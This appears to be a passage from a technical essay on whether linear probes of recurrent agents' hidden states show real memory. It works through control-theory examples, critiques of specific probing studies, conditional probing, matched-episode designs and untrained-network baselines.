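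Control theorists call such a direction unobservable. The word refers to the system's outputs, here the action scores, and not to the agent's observations. For a hidden state with n entries, it is enough to check k from 0 to n − 1. Hogg (2025) explains in *Advanced Control Systems* that A^n is a combination of lower powers of A, so higher powers add no new conditions. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the set of unobservable directions as the largest subspace that C maps to zero and A maps into itself.

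### Two units and one connection

Suppose a hidden state has two units, with A = diag(0.9, 0.5) and C = (0, 1). At each step, unit one keeps 90 per cent of its value and unit two keeps 50 per cent. The policy head reads only unit two and favours left when it is positive. A left cue adds 1 to unit one, a right cue subtracts 1 from it, and neither adds anything to unit two. The corridor and the junction add nothing to either unit.

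After ten steps, unit one holds +0.35 or −0.35. A probe that checks its sign identifies the cue every time, so its AUC is 1.0. But with e = (1, 0), A^k e is (0.9^k, 0), and C A^k e is zero for every k. Unit two is the same after both cues, so the agent is equally likely to turn left after either cue and succeeds half the time, which is chance.

A Stanford lecture gives a similar example in continuous time, where the input drives both units but the output reads only one. The other unit is a "hidden mode", which does not affect the relation between input and output.

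Now let unit one feed unit two with a weight of 0.1:

new unit one = 0.9 × unit one

new unit two = 0.5 × unit two + 0.1 × unit one

The policy head is still (0, 1), so C e is still zero. However, C A e is now 0.1, and in general

C A^k e = 0.25 × (0.9^k − 0.5^k)

The score difference rises to 0.15 after three steps and is still 0.087 after ten. An agent that always takes the higher-scoring turn now goes the right way every time, but one that samples its turn from the softmax probabilities does so only 52 per cent of the time, because a difference of 0.087 barely changes those probabilities. Multiplying C by 50 would raise the sampling agent's rate to 99 per cent without changing the hidden states that the probe receives.

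The agents with and without the connection have the same policy head and the same values in unit one. Inspecting the policy head alone, for example by comparing its weights with the probe's, would suggest that both agents ignore unit one. Finding out whether stored information can affect later actions also requires following the recurrence forward.

### Larger and nonlinear networks

Linear recurrences also serve as memories in practical agents. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) construct a linear recurrence that exactly reproduces the belief's logits, the numbers that a softmax turns into the belief, when the environment's hidden state changes deterministically. If the agent's actions affect those changes, the matrix A depends on the action, and an unread direction e must satisfy C A(a_k) ⋯ A(a_1) e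 = 0 for every possible sequence of actions. The construction shows that a linear memory can contain everything needed for optimal action, but it doesn't show whether a particular policy head reads that information.

Even in a nonlinear network, it is easy to see that a group of units cannot affect the output if they send signals only to one another and the output does not depend directly on any of them. *Realization theory of recurrent neural networks and rational systems* (2019) cites a theorem that a recurrent network can be observable only if it contains no such group. A network without such a group may still have directions that have no effect. Because an LSTM's gates change from step to step, a direction may have no effect in the corridor but change the action at the junction. For small edits, one can replace A^k with the product of the network's derivatives along an episode, but the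 result applies only to that episode.

A large signal in the hidden state may have little direct effect on the output. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) measures how well the two largest patterns of activity in trained networks reproduce the networks' output. The fit had an R-squared of 0.99 in one network but 0.005 in another, because components with no direct relation to the output dominated the second network's activity. A probe may easily decode a variable from such components, though they could still affect the output later.

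These examples suggest looking at the agent's actions as well as its hidden state. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) counts memory as functional only if recurrent agents earn more reward than memoryless ones and the memory influences decisions. It measures this influence as the information the agent's history provides about its action beyond what the current observation provides. For the two-unit agent at the junction, that information is zero without the connection, even though the hidden state holds one bit about the cue. With the connection, it is one bit if the agent always takes the higher-scoring turn. The measure shows that decisions depend on some part of the history, but not which part.

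Allchin's agents sometimes performed poorly even when a probe could decode the state. In a task where the sequence of digits had to end in 1000, the probe's advantage over guessing the most common state was 0.62, but the agents earned only 0.41 of the best possible return. Across nine tasks with clearly suboptimal returns, the probe's advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.65.

This could mean that the agents ignored the state or that they used it badly. In a similar task, where the digits had to end in 101, Allchin edited the hidden state along the decoded direction in five separately trained agents. The edit changed the preferred action to the predicted one in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random edits of the same size. Two agents were at the random level and three were above it. Allchin therefore warns that an agent with a decodable state and poor control may still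 be using that state.

### Agents that hold the cue and fail

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) report a similar case in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. They study exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar observations. Their probing experiment uses a bonus called E3B, which gives a larger reward when an observation is less like those the agent has already received in the episode. One explanation for why E3B helps is that varied experience teaches the network to store more useful information, and they fitted probes to test this.

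One of their tasks, MemoryS13, comes from a standard collection of small grid worlds. According to the Farama Foundation's *Memory* page, the agent sees an object in a small room, then walks through a narrow hallway to a split, where it must choose the matching object from two. Malegaonkar and colleagues reduced the agent's view from 7 by 7 squares to 3 by 3, so it has to search for the first object. In their other probed task, MysteryPath, the agent must follow an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so remembering which squares were safe helps.

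They compared a GRU, an LSTM and GatedDeltaNet, a linear-attention network that also has a fixed-size recurrent state. They trained each with and without the bonus in three settings: MemoryS13, MysteryPath with a reward only for success, and MysteryPath with an "aligned" reward for progress along the path. They probed two separately trained networks in each of the resulting 18 conditions.

For each condition, they replayed a fixed set of 200 evaluation episodes on the final checkpoint and recorded the hidden states. They then fitted a logistic probe on 70 per cent of the episodes, tuned its penalty on 15 per cent and tested it on the rest. The probe predicted the identity of the cue in MemoryS13 and, in MysteryPath, whether a neighbouring square the agent had already tested was on the path.

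One of the study's three controls used probes with shuffled labels, which scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on MysteryPath and about 0.50 on MemoryS13. Three of the 36 shuffled fits differed from 0.5 by more than 0.08, all of them below it. The researchers attribute these differences to small samples, not leakage.

The observation-only probe scored 0.53 on MemoryS13, close to chance. On MysteryPath it scored 0.58 because the environment visibly marks the squares the agent has tested. Untrained networks scored 0.55 to 0.60 on MysteryPath but 0.94 to 1.00 on MemoryS13, since a random recurrent network can also preserve traces of its past input.

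Malegaonkar and colleagues wrote down six predictions before they fitted any probes:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| P1. In MysteryPath with reward only for success, the bonus makes the path more decodable | Wrong. AUC changed by −0.031 for the GRU, −0.051 for the LSTM and +0.016 for GatedDeltaNet |
| P2. The increase is larger for GatedDeltaNet than for the other two | Right about the order, but there was no clear increase |
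| P3. With the aligned reward, the bonus does not make the path more decodable | Right. The changes were +0.003, +0.001 and −0.020 |
| P4. In MemoryS13, the bonus makes the cue more decodable | Untestable, because untrained networks already scored near the maximum. The changes were +0.048, +0.086 and 0.000 |
| P5. The observation-only probe scores at chance | Right for MemoryS13, wrong for MysteryPath |
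| P6. Probe scores correlate with success | Not trustworthy, because the correlation came from differences between the two environments |

The bonus raised GatedDeltaNet's success on MysteryPath from 0.17 to about 0.62, while the probe's AUC rose by only 0.016. On MemoryS13, the GRU and LSTM agents without a bonus succeeded about half the time, which is chance, and none of either network's ten training runs did clearly better. Yet the probe decoded the cue with an AUC of 0.928 for the GRU and 0.876 for the LSTM. With the bonus, average success rose to 0.92 for the GRU and 0.98 for the LSTM. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is using the memory rather than forming it.

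### Was using the memory the bottleneck?

Part of this conclusion still holds after the comparison with untrained networks, because the high probe scores show that a linear reader could recover the cue, whatever produced them. But the scores do not show that the failing agents had learned to form a memory, because those agents' networks scored below every untrained one. Training may even have made the cue slightly harder to read.

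The control also gives reason to doubt that the bonus left the memory unchanged. Adding the reported changes to the scores without a bonus gives 0.976 for the GRU and 0.962 for the LSTM. In both networks, the gap to a perfect score shrank by about two thirds. The scores rose in the networks whose behaviour the bonus rescued, but not in GatedDeltaNet, which already succeeded 76 per cent of the time without it.

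However, the test set contains only 30 episodes. If we treat each episode as one case, an AUC near 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.05. With only two networks per condition, the increases could be noise, and Malegaonkar and colleagues call their estimates directional.

Another possible bottleneck is that the agents often failed to look at the cue, which would leave them with no memory of it to use at the split. Malegaonkar and colleagues call the failing agents "cue-blind" and say the bonus works on MemoryS13 because it gives the agent a reason to seek the cue.

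A high AUC may seem to rule this out, but it depends on which steps the probe scored. Suppose the cue is perfectly readable at a share f of the scored steps and absent at the rest, where the probe outputs a probability near one half. The probe then ranks a random pair of steps, one from each cue, correctly unless the cue is absent at both, in which case the ranking is a coin toss. This gives

AUC = 1 − (1 − f)² / 2

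An AUC of 0.876 then requires the cue to be present at only 50 per cent of the steps, and an AUC of 0.928 at 62 per cent. If the cue were present at the same shares of arrivals at the split, an agent that used it whenever it was present would succeed 75 or 81 per cent of the time, respectively. A success rate of 50 per cent would then be good evidence that the agents did not use the cue they had stored.

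But the share of steps at which the cue is present can differ greatly from the share of episodes in which the agent sees it. For example, an agent might see the cue in 20 of 200 episodes and then wander for 200 steps, while in the other 180 it walks to the split in 15 steps without seeing the cue. The cue is then present at 60 per cent of all steps, and the AUC is 0.92. Even if the agent used the cue perfectly, it would succeed in only 55 per cent of episodes, because it has to guess in nine out of ten.

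Malegaonkar and colleagues do not say whether their main scores include steps before the agent has seen the cue. They do plot the AUC against the number of steps since the cue was visible, and it stays high as the agent travels to the split. This is good evidence that the networks retain a cue once they have seen it, but it does not show how often a failing agent has seen the cue by the time it reaches the split.

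It is also unclear which observations each network processed during replay. If every network processed the same recorded observations, the probe shows what a failing agent would remember if shown the cue, not what it sees when it chooses its own route. If the agents chose their own routes and the untrained networks processed the same observations, the untrained scores help the researchers' case, because by the formula above, an AUC of 0.94 requires the cue to have appeared before at least 65 per cent of the scored steps. The problem of long episodes would remain.

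Other results in the study suggest that failing to look at the cue was at least part of the problem. With the standard 7 by 7 view, which makes the cue easy to see, the GRU succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the LSTM 76 per cent, without any bonus. The wider view may also help the agent see the objects at the split, so seeing the cue may not account for the whole gain.

In another task, the environment showed ten symbols on a fixed schedule and the agent had to reproduce them in reverse order. Without a bonus, the same two kinds of network did this perfectly in about 90 per cent of episodes. They could evidently learn to use a much larger memory when they did not have to search for the information to store.

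Malegaonkar and colleagues also cite agents that never reached the goal in MysteryPath when exploration carried a penalty. Those agents learned to stay on safe squares until time ran out, which explains why they never received a reward to learn from, but not why agents on MemoryS13 chose wrongly at the split.

A more direct test would use only episodes in which a failing agent had seen the cue, and compare the probe's accuracy at the split with the agent's success rate. If the probe were nearly perfect and the success rate were still 50 per cent, the agent would be retaining the cue but failing at a later step. That step could be comparing the objects rather than accessing the cue. The correct choice depends on whether the remembered object matches the one in view, and no weighted sum of their identities separates matches from mismatches.

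The small change in AUC on MysteryPath is also difficult to interpret. The probe decoded one neighbouring square at a time, while success requires remembering a whole route. If each agent chose its own moves during the replay, an agent trained with the bonus would have tested different squares and probably travelled further along the path. An equal AUC over a longer stretch of path could mean that the agent remembered more. The result is evidence against each remembered square becoming much easier to decode, but it does not show that the total amount of useful memory stayed the same.

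### The reply from the first view

Those who treat a readable hidden state as a memory can reply that their argument applies only to agents that succeed, so an agent that performs at chance despite a readable cue is not a counterexample. On MemoryS13, an agent must use information about the cue to pick the matching object reliably, and the agents trained with the bonus picked it in more than nine episodes out of ten. On this view, researchers should read the probe's score together with the reward.

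This is a good defence of the claim that a successful agent uses some stored trace of the cue, but it does not show that the agent uses the trace the probe found. In the earlier example of two units without a connection, if the cue writes +1 or −1 into both, unit two holds only +0.001 or −0.001 after ten steps. An agent that always takes the higher-scoring turn still goes the right way. The value in unit one is 357 times larger, so a probe with a penalty on large weights gives unit one 357 times the weight of unit two. The probe is perfect, yet it relies almost entirely on unit one, which never affects an action. Rescaling the units to equal variance before fitting would make the weights equal, but it still would not reveal which copy of the cue the agent uses.

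A further reply concerns how training changes a network. In the linear agent, let g_(t+k) be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the scores k steps after time t. The gradient with respect to the hidden state at time t is

Σ_k (C A^k)ᵀ g_(t+k)

The gradient's component along an unread direction e is the sum of the terms g_(t+k) · (C A^k e), all of which are zero. Ordinary gradient descent on the action scores therefore provides no signal about what to write along e. If training makes a cue much more decodable than it was in the untrained network, the improvement must have started in directions that affect some output, though fixed connections may then copy the cue into unread ones. That output need not be the policy head, because many agents also estimate future reward from the same hidden state, and some have an additional training objective.

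Training can also teach the policy head to use a cue that is already present. In the two-unit agent without a connection, suppose the head starts with no preference for either turn after ten steps. Increasing its weight on unit one raises the success rate at an initial rate of 0.35/4, or about 0.087 per unit of weight, so learning from reward should favour that change. Reward favours it less strongly in MemoryS13, where the correct turn is left or right equally often for each cue, and the cue helps only in combination with the objects at the split.

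Wang, He and Jin (2026) show in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* that a policy can learn from reward to read a memory that training did not create. They froze recurrent networks at their random initial weights and trained only the layers that read from them. The agent received a one-bit cue at the first step, then blank observations, and had to report the cue at the end. Agents with a frozen GRU succeeded every time at delays of up to 128 steps, as did agents with a trained GRU. Agents with a frozen linear recurrent unit succeeded every time at delays of up to 256 steps, compared with 512 for the trained version.

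These results weaken the suggestion that only a probe can use a cue in a random network. They also make the failures on MemoryS13 harder to explain if the cue was present at the split, although Wang and colleagues' agents did not have to search for a cue or match it to an object.

How well an agent uses such a memory still depends on the layers that read it. Wang and colleagues kept the recurrent weights frozen and compared agents on 18 tasks, with the layers directly after each recurrent unit either trained or untrained. Training those layers raised the average return from 0.341 to 0.386 with the GRU and from 0.392 to 0.464 with the linear recurrent unit.

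## Is the information carried from the past or visible in the present?

A probe for an old cue can succeed because the hidden state has kept the cue or because the current observation reveals it. For example, if an agent follows the left wall after a left cue, its current observation indicates which cue it saw. Researchers need to rule out this second explanation before attributing a probe's score to memory.

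### How the present reveals the past

In the simplest case, the current observation still shows the variable. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that some other particular observation came earlier. One of their examples is a page corner that a reader has folded to mark their place. They prove that one can drop an observation from any history that contains an artifact and still predict the next observation equally well. In their experiments, simple learning agents searched a grid for a goal. Agents that could see a shortest path to the goal earned more reward with 16 adjustable weights per action than agents without the path earned with 64. Visible traces can therefore reduce the memory an agent needs while making a probe's task easier. The marked squares in MysteryPath, from which an observation-only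 probe scored 0.58, are traces of this kind.

A variable that changes slowly causes a different problem. Its value ten steps ago is close to its value now, so a probe that decodes only the present value can still score well. Wijmans and colleagues reduced this problem in their study of blind navigation agents. They trained decoders to predict how far the agent had moved since an earlier step, then divided the error by the true distance. A decoder that always predicts no movement then has a relative error of 1 at every delay, even when the agent has moved only a little.

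Slow changes can also make unrelated signals appear correlated. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* warns that gradual drift in neural recordings can produce "nonsense correlations" that appear significant, because standard tests treat successive samples as independent. The study therefore compares some of its results with those from artificially generated sessions. This control helps identify chance correlations, but it would not remove the slow-variable problem, because an agent's past position really is related to its present one.

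The agent's own behaviour can reveal the cue too. In the cube-reaching task from *T4CT*, a linear probe on the current images and the robot's state was 20 per cent accurate at identifying the chosen cube when the cubes appeared, which is chance level. Two frames later it was 97 per cent accurate, because the arm had started to move. Probe accuracy averaged over the whole reach would therefore mostly reflect the visible position of the arm.

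Krumin, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Decision and navigation in mouse parietal cortex*, found a similar effect in mice that ran along a virtual corridor and turned left or right at the end. Neurons in the parietal cortex seemed to fire in one sequence before left turns and another before right turns, but the mice began to veer towards their chosen side well before they reached the end. A model that used only position and heading predicted the activity of 7,646 neurons better than a model that used position and the final choice. Adding the choice to position and heading improved the correlation with the data by only 0.4 per cent, while adding heading to position and choice improved it by 6.1 per cent.

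An agent without recurrence can use its behaviour as a clock. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to experience an interval between two signals and then wait equally long before looking at a target. A purely feedforward agent learned the task, though less accurately than an LSTM agent. After the first signal, it moved its gaze along a fixed path, so where it was looking indicated how much time had passed. Activity in its hidden units differed between intervals, although the network carried no internal state from one step to the next.

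Time within the episode can also reveal other variables. In a task from *Memory Gym* (2023), a set of memory tests for agents, the agent receives a full list of commands and has to carry them out in order. An agent without memory was ineffective, but it completed 9.6 commands when it also received the current time step. The time step replaced a memory of how many commands the agent had already completed.

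A probe's accuracy can be misleading when the cue is related to the time step. Suppose the corridor takes 20 steps after a left cue and 10 after a right cue. Every state recorded after step 10 then comes from a left-cue episode. A probe that can read only the time step, and answers "right" through step 10 and "left" afterward, has a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Scoring the probe separately at each time step that includes episodes with both cues removes this advantage.

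### Measuring what the hidden state adds

Retention requires I(h_t; c | o_t), the information about the cue c that the hidden state adds to the current observation, to be above zero. To estimate this quantity, researchers fit one probe to the observation and another to the observation and hidden state together, then compare their losses on held-out episodes:

gain = L(o_t) − L(o_t, h_t)

L is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the true cue. The gain is therefore measured in bits, and is at most about one bit for a cue with two equally likely values. It can be negative because the second probe has many more inputs and may overfit, so each probe needs its own tuned penalty.

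Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced this comparison for language models in *Conditional probing*. Researchers had more commonly fit one probe to the baseline and one to the representation alone, then subtracted the scores, which can miss a real memory. Suppose that in half of all episodes the cue is visible in the current observation and absent from the hidden state, and in the other half the reverse is true. A probe on either source alone can decode the cue in half the episodes and is at chance in the rest, so each probe has an average loss of 0.5 bits and the difference is zero. A probe on both sources has a loss of zero, so adding the hidden state to the observation gives a gain of 0.5 bits, which is what the hidden state contributes.

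Hewitt and colleagues measured how much information about parts of speech two successive layers of the language network ELMo each added to the input words. The usual subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, which suggests that the second layer had lost a fifth of the information. Their method gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so half of the apparent loss was of information already available from the words.

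With linear probes, a positive gain can occur even when the agent has not retained the cue. Suppose two lamps at the junction are either both on or both off after a left cue, while exactly one is on after a right cue, with all four patterns equally common. The observation reveals the cue completely, but a logistic regression on the two lamps can do no better than assign each cue a probability of one half, because neither lamp alone is informative. If the network computes whether the lamps match and stores the result in h_t, adding the hidden state lowers the probe's loss by one bit, although the information came from the current observation.

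In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues found that probes on the agent's cell state did far better than probes on the raw observation. They made this comparison to test whether the agent or the probe had worked out the agent's future moves. The result does not show that the agent remembers something it can no longer see, because the observation shows the entire board.

The baseline can separate computation from memory only if it can compute too. One option is a nonlinear probe on the observation. Another is to run the agent's own network on the current observation from the initial hidden state and include the resulting vector f(h_0, o_t) in the baseline. That vector includes whatever the network computes from the present observation but nothing from earlier in the episode. The network may process an isolated observation unusually, so trying both options is safer.

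A separately trained feedforward agent is a rougher baseline. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) fitted linear position decoders to several maze-running agents. In one maze, the decoders for the feedforward agent and a plain LSTM agent were both about 50 per cent accurate, so comparing them gives no evidence that the LSTM's position information depended on memory. The decoder for another recurrent agent was 85.5 per cent accurate. But separately trained agents can take different routes and learn different visual features, so a gap in decoding accuracy may have causes other than memory.

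Researchers must also decide what counts as the present. Many agents receive their previous action as an input, so the baseline should include it along with the image or sensor readings. The baseline should also include the time step if it could reveal the variable. It is less clear whether to include the agent's true position. If the agent can't observe its position and has to track it over time, a hidden state that contains the position already shows some memory. Adding the true position to the baseline then tests the narrower claim that the hidden state contains the cue as well as the position.

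This narrower test can also miss a memory. If an agent always moves to the left side of the corridor after a left cue, its position predicts the cue perfectly, and the hidden state cannot improve the prediction, whether or not the network has stored the cue separately. Krumin and colleagues had this problem when they compared heading with choice in mice. They excluded the parts of the corridor where the two were too closely related to tell apart, which always included the end. In such cases, no analysis of recorded episodes can separate the explanations, so the experimenter has to change the episodes.

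### Pairs with the same history since the cue

A stronger design uses pairs of episodes that begin with different cues and are identical afterwards. If the cue disappears after step s, the later hidden state depends only on h_s and the inputs since then:

h_t = F(h_s, o_(s+1), a_(s+1), …, a_(t−1), o_t)

When all later observations and actions are the same in both episodes, any difference between the two hidden states must come from h_s, and so from the period when the cue was visible. Position, elapsed time and the last action are also the same, so they cannot explain the difference.

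This design also rules out an explanation that conditioning on o_t does not. An agent might drift left after a left cue, see the left wall, forget the cue, and infer it from the wall again a few steps later. When the wall is out of view, the hidden state contains information that the current observation lacks, but that information comes from the last glimpse of the wall, and the network may never have held it for more than a few steps. In a matched pair, the agent sees the same walls after both cues.

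In a simulator, researchers can create such pairs by scripting the actions. They show the agent a left or right cue, move it along the same route with the same random events, and run the network on the resulting observations. They should vary the route, corridor length and scenery between pairs. They fit the probe on some pairs and test it on others, checking whether it gives a higher score for "left" to the hidden state from the left-cue episode. Chance accuracy is one half, and anything that affects both hidden states equally cancels out of the comparison.

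Matching the observations is not enough to show that information is carried from the past, because the agent's current behavior may also contain it. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a virtual T-maze in which the experimenters fixed the heading and sideways position of mice in the stem, so a mouse saw an identical scene on every trial with the same cues. The mice still ran differently on the treadmill before left and right turns, and the experimenters could decode the coming choice from these movements. An artificial agent that receives its last action as an input could have the same problem.

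Scripted actions may take the agent through histories that it would never produce itself, and the network may retain the cue less well in them. If a probe's score falls when the actions are scripted, either the agent was relying on its route to preserve the cue or the unfamiliar inputs disrupted its memory. Taking the scripts from the agent's own episodes reduces this disruption. A high score under scripted actions is easier to interpret, because the hidden state has kept the cue without help from the route.

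Some tasks come close to this design without scripts. In *Chameleon*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built real-robot tasks, including a shell game, in which the scene at the moment of decision does not show the right choice. Their robot policy chose correctly 80.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20.4 per cent for a version without memory. The memoryless version is a useful check on the task, because it could have done nearly as well only if the scene revealed the answer.

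### A drone's past position

The study by Conrad and colleagues shows how much these controls matter. Ridge probes for the drone's past position and its past distance to the nearest aircraft scored between 0.72 and 0.84 at a lag of 10 steps, and between 0.55 and 0.64 at a lag of 30. Conrad and colleagues conclude that the hidden state retains information "no longer directly available in the current observation", and describe the decline as a gradually fading memory trace.

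We can calculate from the drone's speed how well a probe could do without any memory. The drone flies at a constant 1.5 metres per second and each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so it can end up at most 1.5 metres from its starting position after 10 steps, and at most 4.5 metres after 30. If its positions are spread uniformly over the region, a square with sides of 20 metres, each coordinate has a variance of 20²/12, or 33.3 square metres.

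Now suppose a probe guesses that the past position equals the present one. Its squared error is at most 1.5² = 2.25 after 10 steps and 4.5² = 20.25 after 30 steps, shared between the two coordinates. Averaged over the coordinates, its score is therefore at least

10 steps: 1 − (2.25/2)/33.3 = 0.97

30 steps: 1 − (20.25/2)/33.3 = 0.70

Both values are higher than the scores Conrad and colleagues report. The guess also requires only what the agent can currently observe, because the observation includes the distances to the region's boundaries, which determine the drone's position. Conrad and colleagues sometimes hide the traffic and the destination from the agent, but not these distances. They report no probe trained only on the observation, so their scores for past position do not show that the hidden state retains that position.

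The hidden state could produce similar scores without holding any record of past positions. The probes recover the current position from it with a score of 0.80 to 0.86, so it contains a somewhat blurred version of the present. Under the same assumptions, and with the drone flying straight, positions 10 steps apart have a squared correlation of 0.97, and positions 30 steps apart have one of 0.72. If the hidden state tells us about the past position only through the present one, we can multiply these figures by the score for the current position:

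| Steps earlier | Expected for position, with no memory of it | Reported for position and distance together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.64 |

Forgetting could explain the decline between 10 and 30 steps, but so could the drone simply moving away from its earlier positions.

These figures assume that the positions are uniformly spread, which gives each coordinate a standard deviation of 5.8 metres. If it were only 4 metres, because the drone spends most of its time near the centre, the simple guess would still score at least 0.93 after 10 steps, but after 30 steps it would be guaranteed only 0.37. Memory could then account for more of the reported scores at 30 steps. An observation-only probe fitted to the same flights would measure how much of the score the current observation can explain, without any assumption about the spread.

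We can't repeat the calculation for the nearest aircraft because Conrad and colleagues do not report how much that distance varies. The other aircraft fly at 0.5 metres per second, so the distance to any one of them changes by at most 0.2 metres per step. The probe scores 0.72 for the current distance and no lower for the distance 10 steps earlier. If the probe could recover the earlier distance only through the current one, we would expect a lower score, so this is slight evidence that the agent retains information. However, the agent sees other aircraft with a delay because the simulator updates their positions only every two to six steps, so the current observation may contain more information about the recent past than about the present.

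The same probes also predict the distance to the nearest aircraft 10 and 30 steps into the future, with scores of 0.70 and 0.69. The agent cannot remember the future, so these scores must come from information in the hidden state about the present and the agent's coming actions. The score for 30 steps ahead is higher than any of the scores for the past. The comparison is not exact, because future values are often close to present ones near the end of a flight. Still, the past scores would be stronger evidence of memory if they were clearly higher than the future scores.

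The destination would be a stricter target for a memory probe in this simulation, because the agent sees it only intermittently and its location is hard to infer from the boundary distances. Conrad and colleagues do probe for the destination. Scoring that probe only during the forty-step stretches when the destination is out of view, and comparing it with an observation-only probe, would directly test whether the hidden state retains the destination's location.

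### Interrupted flights and transplanted memories

Conrad and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when a safety system or a human pilot temporarily takes over. The network continues to receive observations and update its hidden state, but another controller chooses the actions. They simulated pairs of flights with the same starting conditions and random seed. One flight in each pair ran without interruption, and in the other a supervisor took over for 10 or 20 steps, starting at step 100 or 140. They ran 500 pairs for each setting.

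After control returned to the agent, probes recovered less information from the hidden states of interrupted flights than from those of uninterrupted flights. A probe fitted to uninterrupted flights might do badly on interrupted ones only because the network encodes the same information differently, so Conrad and colleagues used two further measures. For the corrected gap, they subtracted an estimate of the extra error caused by applying the probe to unfamiliar hidden states. For the within-arm gap, they compared two probes, one fitted and scored on interrupted flights and the other on uninterrupted flights.

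The corrected gaps were largest for past quantities and those related to the agent's next action, and generally smaller for current quantities. Conrad and colleagues explain that new observations can restore knowledge of the present but not of the past. This pattern is better evidence of memory than the scores for past position, since both kinds of flight supply current observations. But an interruption also changes the route. If a supervisor makes the drone turn sharply, its present position may be less useful for predicting where it was 30 steps ago, and the score would fall even if the agent had no memory. An observation-only probe fitted to each kind of flight could measure this effect.

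Larger gaps were associated with more failures. Conrad and colleagues divided the interrupted flights into four groups by the size of the corrected gap and counted how often the interrupted flight failed although its uninterrupted partner succeeded. This lost-success rate rose from 39 per cent in the group with the smallest gaps to 54 per cent in the group with the largest. The association remained after they controlled for the drone's displacement, its heading error and the distance to the nearest aircraft when the agent regained control. However, they measured the gaps after that moment, so a flight that was already going wrong could have produced both unusual hidden states and a failure. Controlling for the situation when the agent regained control would not rule this out.

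Conrad and colleagues avoid this problem with a transplant experiment. When the interruption ended, they copied the hidden and cell states from the interrupted flight into the matched uninterrupted flight. The drone's position, the surrounding traffic and the current observation stayed the same. The transplant raised the subsequent collision rate by 4.6 per cent, though they do not specify whether this means percentage points.

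Only the carried vectors changed, so the increase must come from something the network had stored before that moment. The agent's memory therefore affects its later behaviour, regardless of what the probes can decode, but the transplant does not show what was stored. The transplanted state comes from a drone that was somewhere else, so it may contain a wrong estimate of the current position or the surrounding traffic. This could cause collisions even if the network never stored a past position.

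Conrad and colleagues also ran a version of the matched-history design. They took the hidden states from a pair of flights at the end of the interruption, then gave both networks identical observations. The networks still issued different steering commands, and the carried contents of the cell state contributed most to this difference. The hidden states became more similar as the networks received more identical observations. They converged much less in real flights, where each drone followed its own route and received different observations. Much of the lasting difference between the flights therefore came from the agent's altered route, which kept changing what it saw.

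## Did training create the memory?

A matched pair of episodes can show that the hidden state carries an earlier cue, but not that the agent learned to carry it, since random recurrent weights also preserve traces of earlier observations. To find out what training added, researchers run an untrained-network control, feeding the same observations to a randomly initialised copy of the network and fitting the same probe to its hidden states.

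Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can change how we interpret a probe's score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examines a network that learned to assemble molecules step by step. Linear probes for a molecule's drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Probes for molecular size and weight scored slightly higher on the untrained copy. That network only had to represent the molecule it was currently receiving, whereas a recurrent network must keep information after the input is gone. Recurrent networks with random weights often do this too. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020), a study of speech models, notes that language researchers had decoded substantial information from untrained recurrent networks.

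### How random weights preserve an input

In a linear recurrent network that starts from zero, the hidden state is a sum over everything the network has received:

h_t = B o_t + A B o_(t−1) + A² B o_(t−2) + …

If the matrix A shrinks the hidden state at each step, older observations contribute less, but their contributions normally never reach exactly zero.

A single unit adds all these contributions into one number, so a reader cannot tell them apart. Several units that fade at different rates make this possible. Suppose two units keep 90 and 50 per cent of their values at each step, and both receive the same input. If we consider only the last two inputs, then

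unit one = o_t + 0.9 o_(t−1)

unit two = o_t + 0.5 o_(t−1)

Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by 2.5 gives exactly o_(t−1). A linear probe can do this whenever the two rates differ. By the same method, a linear probe of n units can usually separate the last n inputs. *Memory of Recurrent Networks* discusses proofs of this result for linear networks, but points out that many published numerical estimates contradict it.

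The weights needed to separate the inputs can be very large, which is one reason a real probe may fall short of the theory. With three units that keep 90, 80 and 70 per cent of their value at each step, recovering the input from two steps ago requires weights of 50, −100 and 50. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each unit then produces a typical error of 1.2, which is larger than a cue of +1 or −1.

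### Reservoir computing and echo states

Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, used these traces for computation. Jaeger left a random recurrent network unchanged and trained only the weights from its units to the output. In the first example, the network had 100 units and 5 per cent of the possible connections between them. It received a sine wave, u, and had to output ½u⁷. Jaeger ran it for 300 steps, discarded the first 100 and fitted the output weights to the rest by linear regression. The mean squared error on new data was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

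Jaeger described the network as a "reservoir" of activity that the output weights read. Wolfgang Maass and colleagues independently developed a similar method, the liquid state machine, and both are now called reservoir computing. Fitting the output weights is the same calculation as fitting a linear probe, so every untrained-network control is a small reservoir computer, and a high score from one should not be surprising.

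A network has the echo state property if its input history alone determines its current state. If two copies of such a network start from different hidden states and receive the same inputs, their hidden states converge. For networks with a tanh nonlinearity, Jaeger proved that the property holds if the recurrent weight matrix shrinks every vector. The property fails if the matrix has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value and the input can be zero.

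Wang and colleagues point out that forgetting the starting state is different from forgetting the inputs, since a network that forgets its starting state still responds differently to different input histories. But a cue does fade in such a network, because it leaves the network in one of two states, and those states converge if all later inputs are the same.

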